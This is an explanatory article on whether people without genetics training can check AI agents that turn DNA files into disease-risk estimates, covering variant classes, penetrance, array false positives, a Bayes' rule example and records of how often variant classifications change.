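# Can people without genetics training oversee AI agents that interpret their genomes?

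## How an AI agent turns a DNA file into a risk estimate

Personal genome interpretation means reading one person's DNA for information about disease risk, drug response or ancestry. It used to take a laboratory or a testing company. In 2026 anyone with a DNA file and a computer can give the job to an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in several steps using tools such as file readers and database queries. The agent finds variants in the file, looks them up, reasons about them and writes up the person's risks. The reader is often a lay user, someone with no training in genetics or medicine, and no specialist has to see the write-up first. It is still unclear whether lay users can notice when the agent is wrong. This matters most when the agent overstates the risk from a single variant.

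### Variants, copies and files

The human genome is about three billion base pairs long. A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from the reference sequence geneticists use for comparison. *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015) recommended the term "variant" because people wrongly took "mutation" to mean harmful and "polymorphism" to mean harmless.

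Most consumer tests use a genotyping array, a chip that reads a preselected set of positions. Sequencing reads nearly the whole genome. The bioinformatician Manuel Corpas has published an array file and a sequence of his own genome as demonstration data for ClawBio, a library of genomics tools for AI agents. The array file covers about 600,000 variants, while the sequence contains about 4 million single-letter variants and another 600,000 small insertions and deletions. Arrays are also unreliable for very rare variants, and variants that cause serious disease tend to be very rare. A repeat test in a clinical laboratory, called a confirmatory test, establishes whether such a variant is really there.

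People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent. One altered copy is enough to cause a dominant condition, while a recessive condition such as cystic fibrosis takes two. An agent therefore has to correctly identify both the variant and the number of altered copies.

### Classes, penetrance and risk

Laboratories sort variants into five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. A variant of uncertain significance (VUS) is one for which the evidence does not yet show whether it is harmful. Laboratories assign the classes using the ACMG/AMP criteria, which Richards and colleagues wrote for the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology. *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?* counts 28 criteria, which draw on evidence such as how common the variant is, what laboratory experiments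 found and whether the variant is inherited along with the disease in families. The scheme covers only Mendelian disease, meaning conditions that changes in a single gene can cause, and a laboratory that classes a variant as pathogenic should always name the condition and inheritance pattern. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* (Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues, 2026) described the pilot of a forthcoming points-based successor in March. The pilot calculator from ClinGen, a consortium that curates clinical genetics, carries a warning that the standards are a draft and the calculator is not for clinical use.

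"Likely" in these class names means more than 90% certainty, a threshold that Richards and colleagues themselves call arbitrary. *Current genetic diagnostics in inborn errors of immunity* puts pathogenic above 99% and uncertain significance from 10% to 90%. These percentages express confidence that the variant can cause disease. They are easy to misread as penetrance, which is the proportion of carriers who develop the disease by a given age. Even when a variant is almost certainly pathogenic, most of its carriers may stay healthy.

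Absolute risk is a person's chance of getting a disease, and relative risk compares that chance with other people's. Many genetic studies report a related measure, the odds ratio, which means little without a baseline risk. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 1,000 people who lack a variant with an odds ratio of 70. Non-carriers have odds of 1 to 999, so carriers have odds of 70 to 999. That is a chance of about 6.5%, so more than nine in ten carriers stay well. If the disease instead affects 5 in 1,000 non-carriers, the same odds ratio gives carriers a chance of about 26%.

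Unlike a single-variant risk, a polygenic score adds up the small effects of many variants, often thousands, and usually ranks the person against a comparison group. Someone at the 75th percentile for heart disease scores higher than three quarters of that group, which doesn't mean they have a 75% chance of heart disease. The ranking depends on who is in the underlying studies. When launching ClawBio, Corpas noted that about 86% of participants in such studies have European ancestry and that the scores perform poorly across populations.

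Agents get most of their variant classifications from ClinVar, a public archive to which laboratories and expert panels submit them. The makers of Genomi, an open-source DNA tool for agents, say ClinVar holds more than 6.8 million submissions on more than 4.5 million variants. ClinVar uses stars to show the level of review. According to *PRESCOTT*, one star means that a single submitter gave an interpretation with evidence, two stars mean that at least two laboratories agree, and three stars mean that an outside panel reviewed the variant. *Diagnostic yield and clinical relevance of expanded germline genetic testing* notes that ClinVar labels an entry as conflicting when submitters disagree.

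A lookup often ends without a clear answer. *The Spectrum of Genetic Causes of Familial Hypercholesterolemia Phenotype* counted 10,810 ClinVar variants in three cholesterol genes in December 2025. Of these, 2,464 were pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Another 3,669 were of uncertain significance and 1,236 had conflicting classifications, which together make up about 45% of the total. Submitters had wrongly linked more than 60% of the variants in one of the three genes, *APOB*, to both high and low cholesterol.

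### One file, step by step

*Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) defines a genomics agent as a system that decides, while it runs, which tools and settings to use, how to handle errors and whether an intermediate result is good enough. In the paper's illustrative case, an agent searches the protein-coding DNA of a patient and both parents for variants that might cause disease. When one program rejects an index file, the agent rebuilds the file and continues. It then produces a ranked list of variants for a human reviewer to evaluate. A consumer's file goes through much the same process, except that the consumer reviews the results.

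The agent first has to read the file. An array file lists positions by identifier, such as rs9923231, with the two DNA letters found at each. A whole genome is far too large for a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. As matthewzmd explains in *Show HN*, Genomi therefore converts the file into a database on the user's own computer, which the model queries. Errors at this stage can invalidate every later step. Coordinates depend on which version of the reference sequence the file uses. 23andMe reports rs9923231 from the opposite strand of the DNA, so the software has to convert the letters. Software can also report missing data as normal results. When an auditor gave an early ClawBio skill an empty file, it returned "all-normal" results with recommended doses for 51 drugs. When Corpas and colleagues reran the test on the current release, it stopped with an error.

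Next the software matches the file against markers it knows. Some findings need several positions together, particularly in genes that govern how the body handles drugs, where specialists name each combination of variants as a separate version of the gene. A language model does this poorly from memory. The strongest model in one test was right on 39.6% of inputs from the variants alone and on 96.7% with a table of definitions to consult, according to Corpas, in *What Is Agentic Genomics?*

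Once the agent has a list of variants, it looks them up in databases. ClawBio's lookup skill takes one variant identifier and searches nine databases, including ClinVar and gnomAD, a catalogue of how common variants are. The search returns a disease class, a frequency, statistical associations with traits, and perhaps an effect on gene activity in the liver.

Laboratories leave the weighing of this material to specialists. Richards and colleagues warn that disease databases often contain wrongly classified variants, including some from peer-reviewed papers, and they strongly recommend that a board-certified geneticist or equivalent interpret clinical results. An agent has to decide whether an old submission outweighs a newer one and how to handle conflicts. One person's file also lacks some of the evidence, such as whether a variant and a disease are inherited together in the user's family.

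The agent then converts the class or association into a risk by finding a figure in the literature and applying it to the user. For a sound estimate, it needs a penetrance figure from people comparable to the user, as well as the user's age, sex and family history. A DNA file doesn't contain most of this information. If the figure comes from families who sought testing because relatives were already ill, it will probably be too high for someone who took a test out of curiosity.

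Last, the agent writes the report. It chooses what to put at the top, whether to give a risk as a multiple or a percentage, and how much of the uncertainty from earlier steps to mention.

### What the tools show and what they leave out

OpenClaw is an open-source program for running AI agents, and users can extend it with skills, which are packages of instructions and code. ClawHub's *Personal Genomics* lists a skill that checks a consumer or whole-genome file against more than 1,600 markers. It produces a text report and a PDF for the user, and a summary sorted by priority for the agent. The instructions name findings that the agent must always raise. These include two copies of the ε4 version of the *APOE* gene, with "~12x Alzheimer's risk", and HLA-B27, an immune gene version linked to an inflammatory disease of the spine, with an odds ratio of about 70. The instructions give no absolute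 risk for either. The skill does advise genetic counselling for two copies of ε4 and for any pathogenic cancer variant, and it warns that a negative result does not rule out a cancer syndrome. That warning is necessary because its "comprehensive" *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* panel belongs to a hereditary cancer category with 41 markers in all.

The developer, wkyleg, later tried to make the skill report uncertainty more openly. In the release notes, *Personal Genomics Skill v4.4.0*, wkyleg promises ranges for polygenic scores and a literature citation for every marker, but the two relative figures did not change. The sample output in *Personal Genomics v5.0.0* labels one copy of ε4 "elevated", which a user cannot convert into a probability, and puts a heart disease score at the 75th percentile, with "moderate" confidence and no range.

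ClawBio restricts the language model to interpreting the request and choosing a skill, and fixed code then does the analysis. Many skills save the command, the software environment and checksums so that someone else can repeat the run. This helps auditors but is less useful to lay users, because repeating a run also repeats any mistakes in it. Corpas and colleagues place ClawBio and three other systems in the research-grade tier of their own validation scale and found that none had published the evidence that clinical use would require. ClawBio is Corpas's own project, so this assessment is unlikely to be too harsh.

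Genomi shows more of its work, through a journal of the investigation and a dashboard. Its makers want the agent to establish whether a variant was measured, which reference version the file uses and whether a finding is clinical or preliminary. Product Hunt's *Genomi* advertises 88 tools connected to 30 databases. But the model chooses among them, and a journal of its searches is little help to a reader who does not know which searches it should have made. Reasoning traces, the written steps that some agents display before an answer, have the same limitation.

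General chatbots reach far more people. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. US users can connect Apple Health and medical records, and by default ChatGPT asks permission before using them. The listed connections don't include DNA files, so users have to share genetic results some other way. OpenAI encourages people to verify important information.

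A single conversation doesn't show how much the answer would change on a second try. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, a columnist with early access to ChatGPT's health features repeatedly asked it to grade the same heart data and got grades ranging from F to B. Someone who asked only once would have seen one confident grade. OpenAI said it could not replicate swings that wide, the data were not genetic, and the product has changed since.

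### Oversight as something to measure

Oversight here means noticing that an agent's output is wrong or unsupported and then correcting it, rejecting it or taking it to someone qualified. Two shares measure it:

- the catch rate: wrong claims the user catches, divided by all wrong claims the user sees;
- the false rejection rate: right claims the user rejects, divided by all right claims the user sees.

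Neither the catch rate nor the false rejection rate is informative alone. A user who rejects every claim catches every error but also rejects every true warning. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims, of which 10 are wrong. A user rejects 6 of the wrong claims, a catch rate of 60%, and 18 of the 90 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 20%. Even with these rates, 18 of the 24 claims the user rejected were correct.

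Someone who takes every finding to a genetic counsellor will catch every error the counsellor catches, without exercising any judgement. An experiment that scores how well users catch an agent's errors should therefore count referrals separately from outright rejections, and record whether users refer wrong claims more often than right ones. It also needs a dated answer key, because variant classifications change.

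Understanding a report is a different skill from checking it. A reader may understand that "12 times the risk" is a comparison with other people without knowing whether 12 is the right number. Trust is an attitude rather than a skill, and people who say they distrust AI may still act on what it tells them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, shows up as a low catch rate, however much people say they trust AI.

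### Why most of the evidence is indirect

A direct test would give lay users agent-written reports containing known errors and measure both rates. Most of the research so far has studied other questions. *A Systematic Review on the Generative AI Applications in Human Medical Genomics* (Changalidis, Barbitoff and colleagues, 2025) sorted 172 studies into diagnostic work and the education of professionals, with no category for lay people checking results. Its search ended in January 2025, before ClawBio or Genomi existed. A later review, *Emerging Use of Agentic AI Systems Across Genomics and Transcriptomics Domains*, screened 2,932 records and found ten studies that formally evaluated an agent, for tasks such as designing gene-editing experiments and finding biomarkers.

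Corpas and colleagues argue that people without genetics training cannot oversee these agents. In their view, a researcher with 20 years of experience will recognise an implausible frequency or a dropped filtering step, and a novice will not. This is plausible, but they did not test any novices, and a lay user might catch some errors in other ways, such as asking the agent for an absolute risk or going to a doctor. The case therefore has to rest on indirect evidence, from records of changed classifications to experiments on health advice unrelated to genetics. Applying each piece of evidence requires an extra assumption, for example that people check a claim about a cancer gene about as carefully as advice about a headache.

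## What a user would have to check in a single-variant risk claim

If an agent reports a 70% chance of disease from one variant, a user would have to check that the variant is really in the person's DNA, that laboratories classify it as pathogenic, and that they are right to. The user would also have to check that 70% of carriers develop the disease, that this figure is an absolute risk, and that it applies to someone with this person's family history, ancestry and number of altered copies of the gene. If any of these claims is false, the 70% figure is unsupported. If the agent reports no harmful variant, the user would also have to check that the test would have found one if it were there.

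Breaking each claim into its parts shows what information a user would need to check it, but not how often users look for that information or recognise it when they see it.

### Six kinds of error

| Error | Mark in the reasoning trace | What a lay user could find, and how |
|---|---|---|
| The variant is not there | None: the agent treats the reading in the file as fact | Grounds for doubt, from the type of file and the rarity of the variant. Only a confirmatory test settles it |
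| The class is wrong or out of date | A date, star rating or conflict label, if the agent copies it over | An old class, from a date and a source link. Judging the evidence behind a class takes genetics |
| The penetrance is too high | A percentage, perhaps with a citation | A mismatch, from the source link, for a user who knows what to look for. Choosing a better figure takes genetics |
| A relative risk passes for an absolute one | A multiple with no baseline | The error itself, by arithmetic |
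| Context is missing | None | Family history, from the user's own knowledge, and number of copies, from the file and a source link. Effects of ancestry take genetics |
| The test missed a harmful variant | None | Gaps in coverage, from the testing company's documents. Only a fuller test finds the variant |

Reading the agent's reasoning trace is a poor way to find a mistake. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) does not treat traces as faithful records of a model's internal computation, and notes that even an accurate trace can make an error hard to find. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), traces and their summaries made people more likely to trust wrong answers. The paper suggests this is because step-by-step text resembles how a human expert works through a problem.

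### Errors a user can find with a sum or a link

Users don't need genetics training to notice that a report gives a multiple of the usual risk without a baseline, or to check the arithmetic when they have both numbers. If an agent reports 12 times the usual risk of a disease that 10% of people get, multiplying gives 120%, so either the multiple or the baseline must be wrong, or the multiple is really an odds ratio.

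People also compare a risk with zero when they should compare it with the average. *Direct-to-consumer genetic testing* (Horton, Crawford and colleagues, 2019) describes a British health secretary who said a genetic test might have saved his life. The test had put his risk of prostate cancer by age 75 at 15%, while the average man's lifetime risk is 18%.

A user can more reliably use arithmetic to spot a wrong risk figure than to calculate the right one. *Consideration of inherited cancer risk on a continuum*, a statement by Pal, Christopher and colleagues for the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, compares two women with harmful variants in the gene *CHEK2*. Each variant multiplies breast cancer risk by 2.5. One woman's polygenic score and family history multiply her risk again, by 1.4 and 1.3, and her lifetime risk is 44%. The other woman's very low polygenic score multiplies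 her risk by 0.4, which brings it back to about the population risk of 12%. A user who multiplied 12% by 2.5, 1.4 and 1.3 would get 55% for the first woman instead of 44%, because simple multiplication overestimates large risks.

A lay user can also check whether a variant's classification is out of date. Its ClinVar page shows the review stars, the number of submissions and the date of the last evaluation. Ravi, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reclassification Is All You Missed*, automated this check for people who discuss old test results on Reddit. A language model extracts the gene, variant and test date from a post, and ordinary code then compares ClinVar's classification at that date with the current one. In a trial on artificial posts with known answers, the system found the right variant in 2,314 of the 2,322 cases where the identifier matched a single record. It also correctly declined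 all 1,473 posts that named only a gene. A user likewise needs the exact identifier, because "a *BRCA2* variant" is not specific enough to look up.

Finding a change is easier than deciding what to do about it. Ravi and colleagues had a clinician review 30 draft messages to real posters, none of which they sent. Of these, 27 were factually grounded, but only 15 were fit to send.

A classification that was wrong from the start is much harder to spot. ClinVar staff do not curate the classifications that submitters provide, and the headline classification on a variant page can hide disagreement. An expert panel's classification replaces all others in the headline, and one submission that states its criteria outranks any number that don't. For records from OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders, ClinVar derives the classification from key words in the entry's title or description, and defaults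 to "pathogenic" when the title words match nothing on its list. A user can follow the link to see who submitted each classification, but judging which submitter weighed the evidence properly takes specialist knowledge.

Penetrance errors are even harder to catch, because the number in the trace may be a genuine figure that doesn't apply to the user's variant. Pal and colleagues give the typical lifetime breast cancer risk for variants that disable *BRCA1* as 60% to 70%. For the *BRCA1* variant R1699Q, which laboratories also class as pathogenic, the risk is 24% by age 70. An agent that applies the whole-gene figure to R1699Q overstates the risk more than twofold while citing a respectable source. The same kind of error can understate risk. Harmful *ATM* variants typically give a risk of 20% to 25%, but V2424G gives 43%. A lay user could catch either mistake by searching the cited page for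 the name of the variant.

The calculators that doctors use have the same weakness. CanRisk, a web tool for breast and ovarian cancer, bases its risk figures for carriers on variants that cut the protein short. Pal and colleagues warn that it does not work for variants with unusual penetrance. An agent could run CanRisk correctly for someone with R1699Q and still get the wrong risk estimate, and the user would see only a percentage from a reputable tool.

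A user would also have to check how researchers found the carriers, because this affects the risk estimate. Horton and colleagues give the example of R114W, a variant in the gene *HNF4A*. In a study of people with a genetic form of diabetes, up to 75% of carriers had diabetes by age 40. In UK Biobank, a research cohort not selected for diabetes, the figure was 10%. A lay user who opened the first study could probably tell that it was about diabetic patients, but they would also have to know that this matters and find the second study. Pal and colleagues add that population studies may underestimate penetrance, the share of carriers who develop the condition, so the lower figure is not necessarily right.

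### Errors that leave no mark

If the person does not have the variant, the conclusion can be false even if every step after reading the file is correct. Arrays produce such errors because their software groups the signals from many people's samples into clusters, one for each possible result. The clusters for a common variant are large and easy to tell apart, but a very rare variant may have only one carrier, whose signal is hard to distinguish from noise.

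*Use of SNP chips to detect rare pathogenic variants* (Weedon, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) compared arrays, or SNP chips, with sequencing in 49,908 UK Biobank participants. On the more widely used of two arrays, 99.7% of people without a harmful *BRCA1* or *BRCA2* variant correctly got a negative result, but only 16.9% of positive results were correct. This share, called the positive predictive value, was low because people without a harmful variant vastly outnumber those with one. Consumer files also contain false positives. In *False-positive results released by direct-to-consumer genetic tests*, a clinical laboratory could not confirm 40% of the variants it rechecked. Stephany Tandy-Connor, a genetic counsellor who worked on that study, said in the Science News article *What consumer DNA data can and can’t tell you about your risk* that testing companies often know about mistakes in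 raw data they don't use themselves, but don't always remove them.

A user without genetics training can find out whether the file came from an array and how rare the variant is. A rare variant reported from an array is reason for doubt, but only a confirmatory test can show whether the user has it. In a fictitious case that Horton and colleagues based on real referrals, a woman's raw data appeared to contain a harmful *BRCA1* variant. Her family doctor referred her and a surgeon booked an operation before a laboratory found that she did not have the variant.

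Sequencing largely avoids this error for small variants, mainly because it does not depend on clustering. *Modelling Population Genetic Screening in Rare Neurodegenerative Diseases* puts its accuracy for these variants above 99% and considers the problem solved for clinical purposes, though sequencing is less reliable for larger rearrangements. That accuracy alone would not be enough for rare variants, as the arrays show.

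Missing context is also hard to notice because an agent can leave it out without writing anything false. ClinVar instructs laboratories to label a variant for a recessive disease "pathogenic" even though one copy causes no disease. Someone with one copy may therefore get an alarming report in which every statement is true. They could catch the omission themselves, because the file shows both DNA letters and ClinVar displays the inheritance pattern when the submitter supplied it. Even two copies don't make disease certain. According to Science News, 24.4% of men and 14% of women with two copies of an *HFE* variant develop hemochromatosis, a harmful build-up of iron.

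Family history is the one piece of context that a lay user knows better than the agent. Pal and colleagues put the lifetime ovarian cancer risk from harmful variants in *RAD51C* and *RAD51D* at about 10% overall, but above 30% for women with two affected first-degree relatives. A user who knows that relatives matter can ask whether the agent took theirs into account. Few would think to ask the same about ancestry. Pal and colleagues note that one variant in the gene *APC* is linked to a higher risk of bowel cancer in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent, but pooled studies do not support a link in other populations.

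People are worse at noticing what is missing from an explanation than what is wrong in it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one AI-written explanation each, for a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. The researchers left some explanations sound and altered others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of their reports on the altered ones were probably guesses. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors but did not change how much they said they trusted the system.

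The task was not about genetics, and it was easier than checking a genome report. The researchers asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error, and participants had the picture and text in front of them. Nobody asks the user of a genome agent that question, and the user may never have seen the fact that the report leaves out.

A report can also falsely reassure a user because the test didn't cover a harmful variant or failed to detect it. According to Horton and colleagues, 23andMe's *BRCA* report in 2019 covered three variants out of thousands and would have missed about 80% of people in the general population with a harmful one. Arrays can miss even the variants they are designed to read. Weedon and colleagues studied 107 UK Biobank participants who had harmful *BRCA* variants that the arrays covered, and found that the arrays detected 37. They report that 99.9%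 of negative results were correct, but a negative result told a participant very little, because it lowered their chance of having one of these variants only from about 1 in 466 to about 1 in 700. A user with several affected relatives has good reason to doubt a report that finds no harmful variant, whatever the trace contains.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. For a test that looks for a variant, it reads:

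P(carrier | positive) = P(positive | carrier) × P(carrier) ÷ P(positive)

The vertical bar means "given". P(carrier) is the prior, the chance before seeing the test result that the person carries the variant. P(positive) is the overall chance of a positive result, counting both carriers who test positive and people the test wrongly flags.

In an invented example, one person in 10,000 carries a variant. An array detects 99% of carriers and wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 non-carriers. The variant is classified as pathogenic, and that classification has a 90% chance of being right. If it is right, 30% of carriers get the disease. Everyone else has a background risk of 10%. An agent finds the variant in a user's file and reports a 70% risk, a figure taken from studies of badly affected families.

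Among 10 million people, the calculation goes like this:

1. There are 1,000 carriers and 9,999,000 non-carriers.
2. The array flags 990 of the carriers and about 5,000 of the non-carriers, or 5,990 people in all.
3. The chance that a flagged person carries the variant is 990 ÷ 5,990, or about 16.5%.
4. With a 90% chance that the class is right, 891 of the 990 count as having a harmful variant. The other 5,099 flagged people do not.
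5. Of the 891, 30% fall ill, which is about 267 people. Of the 5,099, 10% fall ill, which is about 510.
6. In total, 777 of the 5,990 flagged people fall ill, or about 13%.

A single variant is either harmful or harmless in everyone who carries it, so step 4 averages over many variants of the same class. The user's risk is 13%, compared with 10% for someone the array did not flag. The agent overstated this increase of 3 percentage points as 60.

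The most valuable question is whether the variant is there at all. Correcting one mistake at a time, allowing for false flags lowers the 70% risk to 20%, while using the true penetrance instead of the family figure lowers it to 30% and allowing for doubt about the class lowers it only to 64%. A lay user could ask this question after learning that a rare finding from an array needs a confirmatory test. They would not need Bayes' rule, which they could not easily apply anyway because a DNA file does not include the array's error rate for each variant. The risk becomes 28% if the confirmatory test finds the variant and falls back to 10% if it does not.

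A user can also question the penetrance step, but only if the agent cites its source. They could follow the link and see that the 70% figure came from families with many affected members. They would then have reason to doubt the figure, but they still wouldn't know that the correct one was 30%.

The prior can also make a positive result more credible. If the user's mother is a confirmed carrier, the user has a 50% chance of having inherited the variant before the test, and a positive array result raises that to more than 99.9%. The file and the array result are the same as before, but dismissing the result as a probable false positive would now be a serious mistake.

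The 90% in step 4 may be too high for someone without symptoms. Pal and colleagues point out that screening healthy people turns up proportionally more variants that laboratories have wrongly classed as harmful, because few of those people have the disease. Biesecker (2019), in *Genomic screening and genomic diagnostic testing*, argues that a genomic result, like any other medical test result, is not conclusive by itself and depends on context. *Measuring disease likelihood in genomic ascertainment* adds that some variants screening programmes report to families will turn out not to cause the disease.

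Even the 13% is only as accurate as its inputs. Pal and colleagues use the term "pseudo-precision" for the false certainty that a single exact figure can create, and suggest giving a range.

### Is checking easier than producing an answer?

People without genetics training may be able to oversee these agents because checking work is often easier than doing it. The AI researcher Jan Leike argues this in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, noting that shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Reviewers for a large machine learning conference spend about 12 hours in total on a paper that took more than 1,000 hours to write, and separate committees still agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check.

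Some parts of a risk claim are easier to check than to produce. An agent may search nine databases to find a variant's classification, which the user can confirm by opening one page. It may sift hundreds of thousands of positions to find one variant, but a laboratory has to retest only that position.

Other checks are more like Leike's own exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell whether a pill contains what the label lists without laboratory equipment, so they can only take it and see how they feel. Wei observes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence while testing it takes years. Similarly, an agent can state a penetrance figure in a second, but researchers have to follow many carriers for decades to establish one. Users can't check the figure against their own experience either, because someone who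 stays healthy until 50 has learned little about whether their lifetime risk was 13% or 70%.

Knowing genetics does not help a reader spot an error in an agent's trace when the deciding fact is missing from it. Suppose two customers' files show the same rare variant, but only one customer carries it and the other's result is a false positive. If everything else the agent sees is the same, it can write identical traces for both. A geneticist does better only because they know to order a confirmatory test, which a lay user can also learn to do. This weakens the claim by Corpas and colleagues that oversight takes years of experience, at least for this kind of error. The claim is not weakened for misjudged evidence or a badly chosen penetrance figure.

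It is also easier to confirm a specific objection than to think of one. A user who would not think to ask how researchers found the carriers they studied can check this once someone raises it, and a second AI model could do so. But models may share blind spots. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) gave five models 100 multiple-choice questions in English and Turkish in February. The models answered 97.7% correctly, but on each of the five questions that produced more than one error, every model that went wrong chose the same wrong option.

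One of those questions required Bayes' rule to find the chance that a woman carries Duchenne muscular dystrophy when her mother is certainly a carrier and her own three sons are unaffected. The prior is one half, and a carrier would have three unaffected sons one time in eight, so the answer is one in nine. Half of the ten attempts were wrong. Five questions are too few to show that a second model is generally a weak check, and newer models may do better.

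Wei proposes preparing an answer key in advance for tasks that are hard to check. For risk claims, the key would be a public table of each variant's penetrance, which a user could consult as easily as a ClinVar page. Such a table could cover only a small share of variants today, because most are so rare that their penetrance is estimated from the whole gene. Pal and colleagues say that clinical guidance for individual variants with reduced penetrance is not yet widely available, with a few exceptions such as R1699Q.

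## Records of how often variant classifications change

Laboratories and hospitals have reviewed their records to count how many variant classifications later changed. These counts roughly indicate how often an agent that relies on old information will report the wrong classification. They don't show whether a user would notice the error, because none of these studies asked patients to check anything.

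### Two rates from one laboratory

Mersch, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of variant reclassification following hereditary cancer genetic testing*, studied the records of a commercial laboratory that had tested 1.45 million people. The laboratory reclassified 2,048 (7.7%) of its 26,670 distinct variants of uncertain significance (VUS). But it had reported those VUS to patients 184,327 times, and 46,890 (24.9%) of the reported results changed.

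The second figure is higher because the VUS that changed were the more common ones. They had appeared in an average of about 23 reports each, compared with about six for those that stayed the same. Every new carrier gives a laboratory another person whose health and family history can count as evidence, so someone whose VUS is shared by many people has a better chance of a clear answer than someone whose VUS is unique to their family. Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026), in *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, a statement for the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, note that 78% of the variants in ClinVar were each submitted by only one laboratory. They infer that most of these variants have probably been found in only one person.

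Definite classifications changed much less often. In the records that Mersch and colleagues studied, 61 of 9,112 pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants (0.7%) moved to a different clinical category, as did 15 of 8,995 benign or likely benign ones (0.2%). So if an agent overstates the risk from a pathogenic variant in a well-studied cancer gene, an outdated classification is unlikely to be the reason. A false positive or an inflated penetrance figure is more likely.

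The testing company Invitae found similar stability in a study of more than two million variants over eight years. Yuya Kobayashi, who worked on the study, describes it in The Scientist's *Genetic Variant Classification*. New data on likely pathogenic and likely benign variants confirmed the classification 99.9% of the time, although "likely" requires only 90% certainty. Only about 0.06% of reclassifications were reversals, such as a change from benign to pathogenic. These figures probably overstate Invitae's accuracy, because the company was comparing its own earlier and later judgements, and a variant with no new evidence could never count as a mistake. Nine in ten variants of uncertain significance (VUS) remained uncertain.

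*The ten year evolution of Sherloc, a points-based framework* covers 2.6 million variants that a laboratory classified with this system. Reversals fell from 0.45% (13 of 2,909) under an early version of the rules to 0.011% (7 of 61,587) under a recent one, though the newer classifications have also had less time to be reversed. Changes in the rules also led to many reclassifications. Of 3,834 variants of uncertain significance that the laboratory classified under the early version and later reclassified, 73% changed class with the help of types of evidence that the early rules did not include.

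### Most variants never get a second look

Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS*, followed 151,368 variants at four laboratories and found that 96.7% kept their class. The figure is high partly because the researchers counted a variant as unchanged if a laboratory evaluated it only once. Two of the laboratories, Labcorp and Quest Diagnostics, kept a record of every evaluation. Among variants evaluated at least twice, 12.3% changed class at Labcorp and 25.2% at Quest.

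*Variant classification changes over time in the clinical molecular diagnostic laboratory setting* (BMJ, 2024) reports similar results from hereditary cancer clinics in Ontario. There, 23.7% of variants were reassessed and 7.2% changed class, or about three in ten of those reassessed.

Re-examining every variant can produce much larger changes. *The importance of variant reinterpretation in inherited cardiovascular diseases* reports on a review of 1,425 variants from 618 people tested for inherited heart conditions. The number of variants in the two harmful classes fell from 289 to 158. Likely pathogenic variants fell from 226 to 77, while pathogenic ones rose from 63 to 81. Some of the tests dated from 2012, three years before laboratories had the ACMG/AMP criteria.

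A classification that has not changed for years may still be wrong. *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* looked for variants that ClinVar listed as harmful in the genomes of people from the general population. Between 2014 and 2020, 11 variants wrongly or doubtfully implied that at least one of these people had an inherited metabolic disease. By December 2020, ten were no longer classified as harmful, eight because laboratories now disagreed. The eleventh was still listed as pathogenic, with no review stars. Submitters had originally classified such variants as harmful after seeing them in a patient, with little other evidence. If an agent had called one of the ten harmful before its classification changed, a user who checked ClinVar would have found the same classification there.

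### Which way variants move

Mighton and colleagues report that 75% to 95% of reclassified VUS move towards benign. Two studies of cancer patients fit this range. *A multicenter study of clinical impact of variant of uncertain significance reclassification* (Makhnoon, Levin and colleagues, 2022) followed people at four US cancer care settings, and *The effects of genomic germline variant reclassification on clinical cancer care* followed people at two sites in Southern California. *Impact of Variant Reclassification* falls outside this range. It covers only VUS that someone had asked the Greenwood Genetic Center to reconsider, probably because they suspected the variant was causing a patient's illness.

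| Study | Variants followed | Share that changed | Share of changes towards benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mersch and colleagues | 26,670 different VUS | 7.7% | 91.2% |
| Makhnoon and colleagues | 3,261 VUS | 7.4% | 88.7% |
| *The effects of genomic germline variant reclassification on clinical cancer care* | 1,816 variants not classed as benign | 17.3% | 90.3% |
| Bennett and colleagues | 151,368 variants of all classes | 3.3% | About 81% |
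| *Impact of Variant Reclassification* | 258 VUS re-examined on request | 27.9% | 37.5% |

Mersch and colleagues counted 26,670 variants of uncertain significance (VUS), of which 178 (0.7%) were later reclassified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic and 1,867 as benign or likely benign. Language models tend to mistakenly treat a VUS as harmful. When an agent does this, later evidence is much more likely to contradict it than to support it.

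Mighton and colleagues advise laboratories not to report VUS to people without symptoms, with a few exceptions such as a strong family history. An agent that lists every VUS in a healthy person's file therefore reports findings that a laboratory would normally leave out. Some people would still want them, and in the survey behind the statement, patients and patient organisations generally favoured reporting VUS in more situations than clinicians and laboratory staff did.

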